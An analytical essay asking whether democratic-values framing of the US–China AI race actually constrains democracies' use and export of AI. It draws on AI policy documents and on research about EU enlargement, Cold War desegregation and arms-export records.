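# Does Democratic Values Framing Constrain How Democracies Deploy and Export AI?

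## What the values framing claims, and how to tell whether it constrains anyone

Values framing presents the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest between democracy and autocracy, in which democracies deserve to lead because of how they will use the technology. One example is the argument that democracies must win because autocracies would use AI to watch and control their citizens. American officials and technology executives are the best-known users of this framing, and the autocracy they have in mind is nearly always China. Dominance framing presents the same contest as one for national power or market share, without any promise about how the winner will use AI. One example is the argument that America must win because the winner will set the world's technical standards.

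Many speakers mix the two arguments, but only the values argument makes a claim about the speaker's own conduct. If democracies deserve to lead because they will not use AI for repression, then a democracy that tracks its own dissidents, or sells a dictator the means to do so, weakens its case. Here, a constraint means a limit on conduct that a government or company would not have accepted without the values framing. Whether the framing ever constrains democracies in this sense is disputed. Some hold that it does, because critics can shame those who use the language into living up to it. Others hold that it changes little, because governments and companies act on law, money and security and talk about values to other audiences. Still others hold that it loosens limits, because a struggle against a dangerous enemy gives governments a standing excuse to set ordinary rules aside.

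### Where the language came from

American talk of an AI race began in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, defence consultants were soon comparing the contest to the space race. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications along with government and think-tank papers, and traces the phrase "AI cold war" to a *Wired* article of October 2018. It distinguishes talk of "competition" from talk of an "arms race" or "cold war", which securitises the subject by presenting the other state as a threat serious enough to justify exceptional measures. It also finds that some commentators came to think leadership in AI could settle the ideological rivalry between democratic and authoritarian government, because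 AI is useful for surveillance and for running a state.

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, built much of its 2021 final report on that idea. Its chapter on alliances, *A Favorable International Technology Order*, proposed a coalition of allies that would develop and use new technologies "according to democratic norms and values" and offer other countries an alternative to Chinese digital infrastructure. The commissioners listed five parts of the authoritarian challenge, including Western firms' loss of market share and democratic backsliding in countries whose governments "may be tempted" to use digital tools against liberal values. They proposed joint work against "illiberal uses of surveillance technologies", and gave a separate chapter to privacy and civil liberties in America's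 own security agencies, where NSCAI wanted the country to remain "a beacon of democratic values". So this early official version of the argument already contained obligations for the side making it.

President Biden applied the same opposition to foreign policy as a whole. At his first press conference, in March 2021, he described a battle between democracies and autocracies over which could work in the twenty-first century, and that December he convened a Summit for Democracy. But his administration's case against China was never purely about values. Its description of China as "the most serious long-term challenge to the international order", quoted by He and Heeks, is about power and rules. Transformer attributes the chip controls of October 2022 partly to a belief among officials that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across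 most intellectual work, would gain an irreversible lead. Officials who believed this would want the controls even if China were a democracy, at least if it were still a rival.

### Amodei's entente

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, turned the framing into a strategy. Amodei runs Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. He expects AI to improve health more or less by its nature, but sees no strong reason to think it will favour democracy or peace in the same way. He notes that it is likely to improve propaganda and surveillance, both tools of autocrats, and concludes that democracies have to tilt the outcome themselves. His proposal, the "entente strategy", takes its name from work at the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

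Under the plan, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority (the stick) and to offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries (the carrot) in return for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. Its adversaries would grow more isolated until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the same bargain as everyone else. Amodei calls the hoped-for result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

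The values framing depends on democracies being safer holders of AI, yet the 2024 essay sets no rule for what members may do with it to their own citizens. Amodei supplied one in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he ranks democracies with advanced AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among those whose misuse of it worries him. He would have democracies use AI for national defence except in ways that would "make us more like our autocratic adversaries", which rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He finds fully autonomous weapons and AI for strategic decisions harder to judge, because a democracy may need them to defend itself.

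By June 2026 the limit had become a condition of membership in Amodei's proposed coalition. *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home, such as a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and an end to bulk analysis of personal data bought from private companies. Countries that are not natural allies could join if they met the standards. But each state would keep full authority over its own affairs, and the essay names no body to judge whether a member has complied. The coalition's leverage would be access to chips and other shared benefits. Withholding these might work on a small member, but it is hard to imagine it working on the United States, which supplies much of what would be withheld.

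Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, rejects the strategy on other grounds in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He calls it fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He worries that nobody would control the AGI at the end of the race, in which case it would matter little whether a democracy won.

### "Democratic AI" as a company's offer

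In March 2025 Christopher Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, sent the White House a letter with proposals for a national AI plan, and used both framings on its first page. Lehane (2025) opened with President Trump's commitment to "America's global dominance", then hoped that "American-led AI built on democratic principles" would prevail over "autocratic, authoritarian AI" from China. He named three such principles: free competition; freedom for developers and users within common safety standards; and preventing governments from using AI to amass power and control their citizens, or to threaten or coerce other states.

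The last of these is a real promise, and an awkward one for a company that sells to governments. Lehane's export scheme shows how loosely he meant to apply it abroad. Countries that committed to democratic AI principles could enter the top group. He reserved the middle group for countries with a record of letting controlled chips leak to China, and the bottom group for China and its few allies. An autocracy with a clean record on smuggling and no close tie to Beijing could therefore reach the top group without holding elections, by committing to use AI in ways that promote its citizens' freedoms.

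In May 2025 OpenAI launched a programme to build data centres abroad and supply localised versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI (2025) described it as a way to spread "democratic AI" and as an alternative to authoritarian versions that governments would use "to consolidate power". The programme was open to countries that "would prefer to build on democratic AI rails", so a country could qualify without being a democracy. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) pointed to a commercial motive, since global expansion would be one key to making OpenAI's enormous investments pay off. The Preamble's *The Myth of "Democratic AI"* went further and treated the phrase as an attempt to pass off a product as an upholder of democratic values. Neither observation proves that the promise is empty, because a company can profit from a promise and still have to keep it later.

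### The American turn to dominance

The Trump White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, keeps only dominance from the pair in Lehane's letter. Its first sentence describes AI as a race for "global dominance". The reason it gives for winning is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The words "democracy", "democratic" and "human rights" do not appear in the plan. "American values" appears several times, usually next to free speech or a complaint about ideological bias. "Authoritarian" appears once, in an instruction to counter authoritarian influence in international bodies.

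Some of the old language remained. The White House objected to Chinese companies shaping international standards for facial recognition, and asked for civil liberties protections when agencies assemble scientific data. The biggest change was in who qualifies as a partner. NSCAI had wanted a coalition of like-minded states with shared norms, while the 2025 plan offers American hardware, models and software to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", subject to American security requirements.

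In October 2026 the White House's *AI Action Plan* page still opened with the race for global dominance. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026), the State Department had prepared a letter in August telling governments to choose between its AI coalition and Beijing's rival framework. About two dozen countries had joined Pax Silica, the American initiative to protect supply chains for chips, AI models and critical minerals. They included Japan, Australia and South Korea, but also Kazakhstan, which is not a democracy, so it would have been hard to justify describing the coalition as a league of democracies.

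The first article of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists democracy and the rule of law among the things to protect from harmful AI. This falls outside values framing as defined here because it concerns AI inside the EU's own market and involves no contest with anyone, although it may restrain European governments far more than that framing does. Britain's government has mostly based its arguments on growth and security, and in 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The allies don't simply follow Washington, either. McElroy (2026), in *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI*, attributed the Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's visit to Europe that September to the search for a workaround. In the United States, the people who still argue that democracies should lead because of how they will behave are now more likely to work at AI companies than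 at the White House.

### Four tests for a constraint

Nobody can observe what a government would have done if its leaders had talked differently, so any claim about whether values framing constrains governments rests on indirect evidence, of which four kinds are available.

One way to tell whether the language constrains anyone is to compare governments and companies that use it with similar ones that do not. If it does, the two groups should behave differently. Comparing the United States with China reveals very little about the effect of the language, because their political systems also differ. A better comparison would be between two companies with much the same products and customers, only one of which promises "democratic AI". Even then, that company may have adopted the language because it was already cautious.

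Timing helps show whether the framing constrains a government. A limit that existed before anyone used the framing cannot be a result of it. The case for constraint is stronger if a government's conduct becomes more restrained soon after it adopts the framing, or less restrained soon after it drops it. A limit that outlasts the framing is ambiguous evidence, because the framing may have helped create a rule that no longer depends on it.

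Another test is whether the speaker gives up something valuable, such as a contract, a market or a military capability. Refusing a sale that the law already forbids gives up nothing. Anthropic's support for keeping chips from China, however sincere it is, is weak evidence that values constrain the company, because Anthropic does not sell chips and the controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Refusing a friendly customer when the sale is legal, or refusing one's own government, would be much stronger evidence.

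The remaining test is whether opponents of a sale or a camera system win by pointing out that it contradicts what the decision-makers have said about democracy. Political scientists use the term rhetorical entrapment for cases where an actor that has publicly invoked a norm is shamed into following it. Accusations of hypocrisy are common and prove little by themselves. Passing the test requires a reversal and some sign that the accusation contributed to it. Even then, opponents usually also argue that the system makes mistakes, costs too much or is illegal, and any of those arguments may have caused the reversal instead.

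The same tests can also show that values framing loosens limits. It does so if those who talk most about autocracy accept fewer limits than their peers, or if supporters of a deployment win by invoking China. Debates over AI regulation are the obvious place to look, since opponents often use this language.

### Other reasons for restraint

Democracies often limit their use or export of AI for reasons unrelated to how their leaders describe the AI race. Independent courts can stop a police force from using an AI system whatever the prime minister has said about freedom. Privacy and surveillance statutes can do the same, and many predate the race. But a legislature may pass such a statute because its members took the values language seriously, in which case the language took effect through the law. The law's date and the debates over it can help show whether that happened.

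Wealth complicates comparisons between democracies and other countries. Long-established democracies are mostly rich, and a rich state differs from a poor one in what it can build, what it needs to import and which trading partners it can refuse. If democracies buy less of some foreign surveillance system, their wealth may be part of the reason.

Commercial interest can lead to restraint as easily as to sales. A company may turn down police or military work because it fears losing customers or staff, then cite a principle as the reason. Strategic interest is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from values, because both favor the same policies toward China. Amodei himself opposes selling chips to the Chinese government on both grounds, arguing that it would use them to build a totalitarian state and might use them to conquer other countries. A decision about such a sale therefore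 can't show which reason determined it. Cases where interest and principle favor different choices are more informative, such as a sale to a friendly autocracy or a government's use of AI on its own population where no law forbids it. A limit in those cases is difficult to explain without values.

### The 2025 change as an experiment

The switch in American language looks like a natural experiment, an event that changes one factor while leaving others alone, so that researchers can compare before and after. Between January and July 2025 the federal government went from values framing, mixed with security arguments, to dominance framing that barely mentioned democracy. The Constitution, most statutes, the country's wealth, the leading AI companies and the rivalry with China stayed the same, which rules out several of the explanations above.

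Too much else changed as well. Transformer describes a new set of officials with close ties to a different group of investors and companies, and an inauguration fund that raised a record $239 million, including $1 million each from Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Several of the new advisers doubted that AGI was near. If it isn't, there is less reason to deny China chips in order to get there first, and more reason to sell American technology everywhere, whatever the officials' values. On the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model good enough to make American officials and investors reconsider the state of the AI race.

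If export rules or police practice loosened after 2025, dropping the values language may not have been the cause. The election could explain both changes, since an administration that wanted fewer limits also had reason to drop the language that went with them.

The experiment is more informative where practices did not change. If a practice continued after the values language was dropped, the language was probably not what had sustained it, and that continuity is more striking given how much else changed in 2025. The main caveat is inertia, since agencies and contracts are slow to change. Where conduct did loosen, the timing fits the loss of a constraint, but new officials and their donors could explain it equally well, and only the details of each case can separate the two explanations.

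## The case that values language binds the governments that use it

A government can lose some of its freedom of action by talking about values, even if its leaders never meant what they said. People who think values framing constrains democracies rely on this idea, so they can concede that most politicians invoke democracy for advantage and still expect the talk to have consequences. Frank Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* (2001) explains how this could happen by studying the European Union's decision to admit the formerly communist countries of Central and Eastern Europe.

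### How rhetorical entrapment works

Most EU members had reasons to keep these countries out. At the start of the 1990s, only three of the twelve members, Britain, Denmark and Germany, wanted an early commitment to enlargement. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland stood to lose farm and regional subsidies to poorer newcomers, and France feared that the balance of power would shift towards Germany. The applicants could not force the members to admit them, because the EU accounted for 40 to 65 per cent of most applicants' trade, while they accounted for no more than about 5 per cent of its members' trade. In the first agreements, concluded in December 1991, the members offered association but protected their own farmers and steelmakers, and described membership as the applicants' objective, not their own. Yet in June 1993 they promised that the associated countries would join, and in March 1998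 they began detailed negotiations with five of them. Schimmelfennig finds no threat or side payment that would explain the change.

His explanation begins decades earlier, with the 1950s treaty that founded the European Economic Community. It called on other European peoples who shared its ideal to join, and Western leaders repeated the sentiment throughout the Cold War. The invitation required nothing of them while Soviet control kept the eastern countries out, and it made the Community look like more than a trading club. After the revolutions of 1989, honoring it would require sacrifices.

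Eastern governments quoted them back. They spoke of a "return to Europe" and pointed out that the Community had admitted Spain and Portugal for political reasons, despite economic problems. Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission, complained of leaders who made fine speeches "with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and opposed trade concessions on Monday. Many of these critics had interests of their own. Britain's Conservative governments, for example, apparently hoped that a wider Community would be a looser one. But the mechanism doesn't require either the critics or the speakers to be sincere.

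A government under this kind of attack can reject the norm, discredit the critic, or argue that the norm does not cover the case. None of these worked well for the opponents of enlargement. Rejecting the norm would have meant disowning the principles behind their own membership. They could not plausibly attack the democratic credentials of Václav Havel or Lech Wałęsa. They could say that the applicants were not ready, but that did not justify refusing to promise them membership later.

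So the opponents stopped objecting openly, though they had not changed their minds. They agreed to small steps that committed them to little at the time, but each step made it more embarrassing to refuse the next. In 1991 France signed treaties with Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia that supported their hopes of membership, while still blocking any commitment by the Community as a whole. Hungary's prime minister then said publicly that he trusted the French president's word.

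Public support for enlargement was low and falling, and no government risked losing an election by opposing it. Opponents instead feared losing standing with other governments. This makes the case a useful guide to AI exports, which are also unlikely to decide many elections.

Schimmelfennig concedes that he has no direct evidence that worries about credibility moved the governments. He works from public statements, and his main sign of success is that opponents stopped objecting, which they might have done for other reasons. The closest thing to testimony is in the memoirs of Hubert Védrine, an adviser to President Mitterrand, who recalled that Mitterrand felt he was in a morally awkward position as long as he resisted.

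### When governments escape the trap

In *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis* (Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2024), six political scientists, including Schimmelfennig, returned to the theory. One of them, Ulrich Sedelmeier, collected eleven vetoes by EU and NATO members against countries that wanted to join. If entrapment worked reliably, a democratic member would veto an applicant only when it could justify doing so by the organisation's own norms. Three of the vetoes fit this expectation, four contradict it, and four are unclear. Greece, a democracy, held up North Macedonia's accession for a decade in a dispute over the country's name.

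Another contributor, Thomas Risse, argues that nobody can entrap a leader who does not want the community's approval. EU institutions could keep reminding Hungary's Viktor Orbán of his commitments to the rule of law without effect. Schimmelfennig largely accepts this. His theory works best where the norm is clear and the government cares about its standing among those who hold it. He adds that strong pressure from voters at home makes a government harder to shame.

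It also matters who appeals to a government's stated values. In the same collection, Sandra Lavenex points out that the EU professes to protect refugees while investing heavily in ways to stop them from reaching its asylum system. Schimmelfennig replies that the EU offers membership only to European states, so refugees from elsewhere have a weaker claim to be treated as part of the community. This is a serious problem for applying the theory to surveillance exports. Havel could address the European Parliament as the president of a future member state, but a dissident whose government tracks him with imported cameras has to rely on journalists and campaigners in the exporting country to point out the contradiction.

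### The Cold War and American desegregation

The American civil rights movement is a closer parallel to the AI race because it concerns how a democracy treated its own citizens while competing with an autocracy. Dudziak (2004) argues in *Brown as a Cold War Case* that this competition helped produce *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 US Supreme Court ruling that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional.

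During the early Cold War, the United States presented itself as the leader of the free world, and segregation gave Soviet propagandists an easy reply. An Australian newspaper called the treatment of Black Americans the most powerful item of propaganda available to Communists. American diplomats reported that racism at home was damaging relations with particular countries. When the Supreme Court justice William O. Douglas visited India in 1950, the first question he faced was why America tolerated lynching.

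The Justice Department filed briefs in *Brown* and in the cases leading up to it, although the government was not a party, and the only reason it gave for taking part was that segregation harmed foreign relations. It told the justices that discrimination raised doubts even among friendly nations about "the intensity of our devotion to the democratic faith". It also quoted Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who called discrimination a source of "constant embarrassment" in daily diplomacy. Governments rarely describe this kind of harm so openly. Political scientists would call it a hypocrisy cost, meaning the support, trust or cooperation an actor loses when others see its conduct contradict its stated principles.

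The State Department had been trying to limit that damage for years. Its pamphlet *The Negro in American Life* (around 1950) acknowledged slavery and presented the progress since then as evidence that democracy was the better system. The *Brown* ruling gave this account the evidence it needed. Voice of America broadcast the news around the world, and the government's information service planned to show audiences in ninety countries a film of Black and white children going to school together in Baltimore. The Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* dismissed the decision as one of America's "demagogic gestures intended for export" and noted how long the Court was allowing for desegregation.

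Civil rights campaigners saw the opportunity too. Walter White, who led the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), wrote to American ambassadors in at least thirteen countries, asking for evidence that the ruling had raised faith in American democracy. Their replies helped him argue that civil rights served American foreign policy, and helped protect the NAACP when opponents were accusing activists of subversion.

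The evidence of a hypocrisy cost is about as good as historical evidence gets for the executive branch, but much thinner for the justices. Dudziak cites no record of them discussing foreign relations as they decided *Brown*, and says that the Court's case files are generally the wrong place to look. She relies instead on speeches, letters and travel papers. In 1954, for example, Chief Justice Earl Warren told the American Bar Association that the American system was "on trial both at home and abroad". She also points to *Dennis v. United States* (1951), in which Justice Felix Frankfurter cited a magazine article as his authority on the danger of communism. She argues that the justices, having weighed the Cold War in such cases, could not have forgotten it when they read the Justice Department's brief. That is plausible, and it shows that they knew the foreign-relations argument, but not that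 any of their votes depended on it.

Later events are harder to reconcile with the binding view. In 1955 the Court ruled that desegregation should proceed "with all deliberate speed", without giving the children who had brought the cases an immediate right to attend a desegregated school. Two years later President Eisenhower sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that nine Black students could attend a white high school, and the foreign press praised him. Arkansas responded with a law that let school officials decide, child by child, who could change schools. Other southern states had similar laws, which kept much of the segregation in place. When the Supreme Court upheld laws of this kind, newspapers that had followed Little Rock in detail did not cover the decisions. Foreign attention affected what foreigners could see, and Dudziak concludes that American prestige seemed to need only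 the abstract principle of *Brown*.

The same rivalry also made life worse for many Americans. In *Dennis* the Court upheld the prosecution of Communist Party members on evidence that they had read and discussed Marx and Engels, and in 1952 it upheld the deportation of immigrants for past party membership. Anticommunists harassed civil rights activists and punished those whose demands went beyond a narrow range. Dudziak argues that the Cold War harmed the movement but also gave it limited leverage.

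### Interest convergence

Dudziak borrows part of her explanation from the legal scholar Derrick Bell. In *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma* (1980), Bell responded to Herbert Wechsler, who doubted that any neutral principle could justify *Brown* because the ruling seemed to trade white people's freedom not to associate with Black people for Black people's freedom to associate with them. Bell replied that the two groups' interests had briefly converged, so there was no real conflict to resolve. He thought Black Americans could generally expect progress towards equality only when it also served white Americans. According to the legal scholar Aziz Huq, the interests Bell had in mind included successive presidents' wish to win "immediate credibility" for America in its struggle abroad.

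Self-interest explains this result, but that interest came partly from the values language. By claiming to lead the democratic world, the United States made its credibility depend on how it treated its own citizens. If it had competed with the Soviet Union only for bases and oil, it would have had less reason to care what Indian newspapers wrote about American schools.

Bell's argument suggests that such limits may not last. By 1980 he saw the interests diverging again, and thought that recent Supreme Court decisions had made integration less feasible as a result. A government that no longer needs to impress a particular audience loses that reason to behave well. This may already have happened with AI in the United States, where in 2025 the White House stopped presenting its AI policy as a defence of democracy.

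### What criticism of other countries does to opinion at home

Values language could also bind a government through its own voters, who might come to expect better at home after hearing their leaders condemn abuses abroad. Bassan-Nygate (2025), in *How Does Shaming Human Rights Violators Abroad Shape Attitudes at Home?*, tested this against a rival idea from psychology called moral licensing, in which a good deed leaves people more comfortable with a bad one.

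In March 2022 she asked 1,200 Americans to read about an imaginary country that violated human rights. Half were told that the US government had condemned the country at the United Nations, and half that it had not. The violations continued in both versions, so nobody could credit the government with stopping them. On a seven-point scale, condemnation raised approval of the US government's handling of the situation from about 3 to 5.3, more than one standard deviation. It also raised the belief that the US government respects human rights from 3.7 to 5.4. But opposition to the use of torture in the United States fell slightly, from 5.8 to 5.6, about a tenth of a standard deviation.

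She ran a larger version that June with 3,000 people and also varied whether the offending country was an American ally. Condemnation again raised both approval (by 1.4 points) and the belief that the government respects human rights (by 1 point). Respondents rewarded criticism of an ally at least as much as criticism of other countries. The fall in opposition to torture was statistically significant only after she controlled for the type of country and respondents' demographics. It seemed to come from people who had read about a non-ally, which is the closer match to American criticism of China.

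These results offer little support for the binding view. The public in these experiments approved more of its government when it talked about rights, but did not become more opposed to torture at home. Support for international law rose slightly in the March experiment, as the binding view would predict, but the increase did not replicate in June. Bassan-Nygate calls such criticism "cheap talk" because it raises approval without committing the government to anything at home.

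However, respondents in the experiments never learned of a government that condemned an abuse and then committed it, and Bassan-Nygate suggests that later research should examine whether governments face consequences for such contradictions. Schimmelfennig's mechanism also does not depend on voters. If values language does bind democracies, the pressure probably comes mostly from allies, courts, journalists and campaigners, since the public does not seem to tighten its standards without prompting.

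### Amodei's version for AI

The most developed version of the argument as applied to AI is Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei argues that democracies should avoid uses of AI that would make them resemble their autocratic rivals. His reason is that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and some of those people will refuse, but AI would remove that limit. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own citizens, but Amodei thinks that tools needing very few operators could get around these too, and that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding. He compares well-armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

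Critics can quote a ban on domestic mass surveillance and point out when someone breaks it, which is harder to do with a term as vague as "democratic AI."

Amodei does not seem to trust values language to restrain governments by itself. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he accepts that the Fourth Amendment already forbids mass surveillance in the United States. But he expects AI to create situations that existing law was not written for, so he wants new legislation or even a constitutional amendment. The limits he proposes apply mainly at home. He would let democratic intelligence services use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". On exports, he worries much more about chips for China than about large data centres in other non-democratic countries, although he accepts that those countries' governments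 could seize the data centres.

Amodei's own position is also awkward. The Decoder points out that Claude reaches government users through Palantir, a data analysis company whose customers include the US immigration enforcement agency. It argues that this does not fundamentally contradict his red lines, but that his products could still help strengthen autocracy at home. A month after the essay, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, reaffirmed his belief in using AI to defeat autocratic adversaries, during a dispute over the limits his company wanted on military use of Claude.

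### What the view predicts for exports and policing

If values language binds governments, those that campaign against Chinese surveillance would refuse some legal, profitable sales of surveillance AI (AI that identifies, tracks or profiles people), even to friendly autocracies. They would also refuse sooner than comparable governments that never made the argument. Most refusals would follow exposure. Someone would document a sale and show that it contradicts a minister's speeches, and the ministry would tighten its licensing because it couldn't defend the contradiction. Ministers who resisted would dispute the facts or vouch for the buyer, and would rarely say in public that repression abroad is not their concern. Arms exports provide an older record of governments facing much the same choice.

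The predictions for the United States after 2025 are less clear. Old statements can remain useful for pressuring governments, as EU applicants showed by invoking a treaty from the 1950s. But an administration that never made those statements, and does not seek the approval of people who did, should be hard to entrap. On this view, American export policy should have loosened more than the policies of governments that kept the language, and AI companies that still promise democratic AI should be easier to shame than the White House.

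Live facial recognition is the obvious test in policing because it is the police technology that critics can most easily liken to China's. It scans the faces of everyone who passes a camera and immediately compares them with a watchlist. If values language binds governments, those that condemn Chinese surveillance should accept limits on live facial recognition at home, and the comparison with China should help win those limits. Police forces will probably answer that searching for a few hundred wanted people is not mass surveillance. This is one of Schimmelfennig's escape routes, accepting the norm but denying that it covers the case.

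Dudziak's history suggests a more modest result, in which values language restrains mainly the surveillance that people notice. Street cameras attract attention, as Little Rock did, but searches of stored photographs and purchases of personal data from private companies attract as little as Arkansas's rules on changing schools did. A government could therefore restrict the cameras while its police expanded the searches, with little criticism. If even the cameras spread as fast in countries that denounce Chinese surveillance as in similar countries that do not, and officials can ignore the comparison with China without consequence, then values language is not binding the police.

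## The case that values language changes little

Democratic governments have promised for decades to consider human rights before selling weapons. If values language constrains them, the effect should show in arms sales, which are better documented than most other exports. Skeptics expect governments to endorse human rights criteria and still sell to repressive buyers, without ever having to choose between the two.

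### Organised hypocrisy

Organised hypocrisy is a gap between the norms an organisation professes and what it does, which persists because its words and its conduct serve different audiences. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *The organized hypocrisy of ethical foreign policy*, apply the idea to Western arms sales. They take it mainly from the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who distinguished between doing what serves one's interests (a logic of consequences) and doing what suits one's role (a logic of appropriateness). Krasner argued that when the two logics conflict in world politics, rulers usually follow their interests but go on endorsing the norm.

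When a government approves an arms sale, it pleases the manufacturer, its workers and a buyer who may be an ally, and its speeches about human rights please campaigners and other democracies. The people whom the weapons might harm cannot vote in the exporting country, and no authority above governments can make them keep their word. Perkins and Neumayer expect rare exceptions, where abuses are so bad or outrage so great that a sale would damage the exporter's reputation.

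Hypocrisy may be too harsh a word, because politicians also have a duty to protect their own citizens' jobs and security, and a minister who approves a sale may be putting one obligation above another. Perkins and Neumayer partly accept this argument. It affects how harshly to judge the minister, but not the prediction about who gets the weapons.

The licensing process also makes the gap hard to challenge. Governments decide case by case and rarely publish their reasons, according to the Asser Institute's *The reality is that arms transfers are fuelling conflicts and civilian suffering* (2026), an interview with the legal researcher Silvia Bortolato. Courts often refuse to review a licence because they regard it as a political act. Ley points out in *Unter Kontrolle* (2026) that Germany's parliament has no say in arms exports. German guidelines rule out deliveries to areas of tension "grundsätzlich"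 (in principle), but Kiflemariam Gebre Wold argues in Wissenschaft & Frieden's *Friedenspolitik mit Waffen?* (2026) that this word sounds like a limit while allowing exceptions.

Opponents of EU enlargement had to argue a single question in public, and they eventually ran out of respectable arguments. By contrast, an export licensing office decides many small cases in private, so the contradiction with democratic values becomes visible only when someone adds up the decisions.

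### What governments promised

The US Foreign Assistance Act prohibits supplying defence items to governments with a consistent pattern of gross human rights violations, according to *Appendix 17A. US export controls* from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Thrall, Cohen and Dorminey (2020) write that Congress passed the first Leahy Law in 1997 to stop security assistance to military units credibly linked to such violations, and that every president since Jimmy Carter has issued directives urging care over arms sales. In Britain, foreign secretary Robin Cook declared in 1997 that Labour would not permit sales to regimes "that might use them for internal repression or international aggression". The European Union adopted a Code of Conduct on Arms Exports the following year.

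These promises concern human rights, and none of the largest democratic exporters had promised to refuse autocracies as such. Arms sales therefore test values framing indirectly, by showing how much a government's stated principles affect whom it supplies.

### Whether a buyer's record matters

The most encouraging result comes from *Foreign Policy in Transition?* (Blanton 2005), which studied US arms agreements with developing countries from 1981 to 2002. It examined separately whether a country was eligible for American arms and how much it then received. During the Cold War, democracies had an advantage in eligibility, but a country's human rights record had no significant effect. After the Cold War, both democracy and human rights mattered for eligibility. However, a poor human rights record did not reduce the amount that an eligible country received.

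This timing fits the binding view, since American leaders talked more about human rights after the Cold War. But the end of the Cold War also removed a strong reason to arm anti-communist dictators, which could have produced the same result.

Perkins and Neumayer repeated the analysis for France, Germany, Britain and the United States, using SIPRI's data on major weapons from 1992 to 2004. They too examined whether a developing country received any arms separately from its share of the exporter's total. They scored human rights on a five-point scale covering political imprisonment, torture and killing, and democracy on a scale from -10 to 10. Their models also included alliances, trade, distance, wealth, armed conflict and military capacity, to avoid confusing the effects of factors such as a buyer's wealth with those of its politics.

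Perkins and Neumayer found that neither human rights nor democracy significantly affected whether a country received arms from the United States, Britain, France or Germany. Countries with worse human rights records received a larger share of American arms, and more autocratic countries received a larger share of French and British arms. Only Germany gave larger shares to more democratic countries, and this effect disappeared when Perkins and Neumayer compared the most autocratic countries with all the rest. When they compared the worst human rights abusers with all other countries, the abusers were more likely to receive American arms at all. Allies and major trading partners were generally more likely to receive weapons.

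They suggest several reasons their American results differ from Blanton's. She counted agreements, including those for small arms, while SIPRI counts deliveries of major weapons. Her models also left out alliances, trade, distance and military capacity. Neither study can rule out that a government sometimes refused a sale on principle, because both look for general tendencies.

### Which weapons, and which refusals

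Armoured vehicles are more useful than fighter jets for putting down a protest, but totals of arms sales lump them together. Johnson and Willardson (2018), in *Human Rights and Democratic Arms Transfers*, therefore sorted major weapons by how useful they are for repression. They ranked armoured vehicles highest and air defence systems lowest among land weapons, and combat and transport helicopters highest and bombers lowest among aircraft. They estimated how a buyer's human rights record affected what it received from the same four democracies between 1976 and 2009. If exporters took their own rules seriously, worse abusers should have received fewer of the weapons best suited to repression.

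Johnson and Willardson found that abuse meaningfully reduced a country's chances of receiving weapons only for American land weapons, and only for buyers scoring seven or more on a scale of abuse from zero to eight. Countries with worse records were more likely to receive American aircraft, including helicopters. Johnson and Willardson suggest that high development costs may put more pressure on governments to export aircraft. When they looked separately at the years after the attacks of September 2001, even the American restraint on land weapons was no longer statistically detectable. All four exporters' sales of land weapons also varied with the buyer's regime. More autocratic countries were more likely to receive them from the United States, Britain and France, while more democratic countries were more likely to receive them from Germany.

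Johnson and Willardson also describe refusals that had a real cost. In the 1990s the United States made the sale of attack helicopters to Turkey conditional on better treatment of the Kurds. Turkey looked for other suppliers, including Russia, but remained a large customer for Western fighter jets. The Obama administration halted a sale of F-16 fighters to Bahrain over human rights, but in March 2017 the Trump administration told the Senate it would go ahead with it.

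Bahrain's imports of major arms in 2021–25 were about nine times those of 2016–20, and 99 per cent came from the United States, according to *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026). These cases suggest that human rights concerns can delay a sale, or shift it towards weapons less useful for repression, without stopping the buyer from arming itself.

### Comparing the United States with China

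De Soysa and Midford (2012), in *Enter The Dragon!*, found in SIPRI data for 1989 to 2006 that Chinese weapons went more to democracies and to countries with better human rights records than American weapons did, and much less to countries in civil war. If professed values shaped arms exports, we would expect the United States to be choosier than China, which makes no promises about its customers' domestic politics. De Soysa told Norwegian SciTech News' *The United States arms most dictatorships* (2011) that the result was a surprise, and attributed it to America selling arms for strategic influence while China mainly wants to make money.

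In a passage quoted on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, the two scholars suggest that democracies may simply prefer Chinese weapons to expensive American ones. They did not conclude that China promotes democracy.

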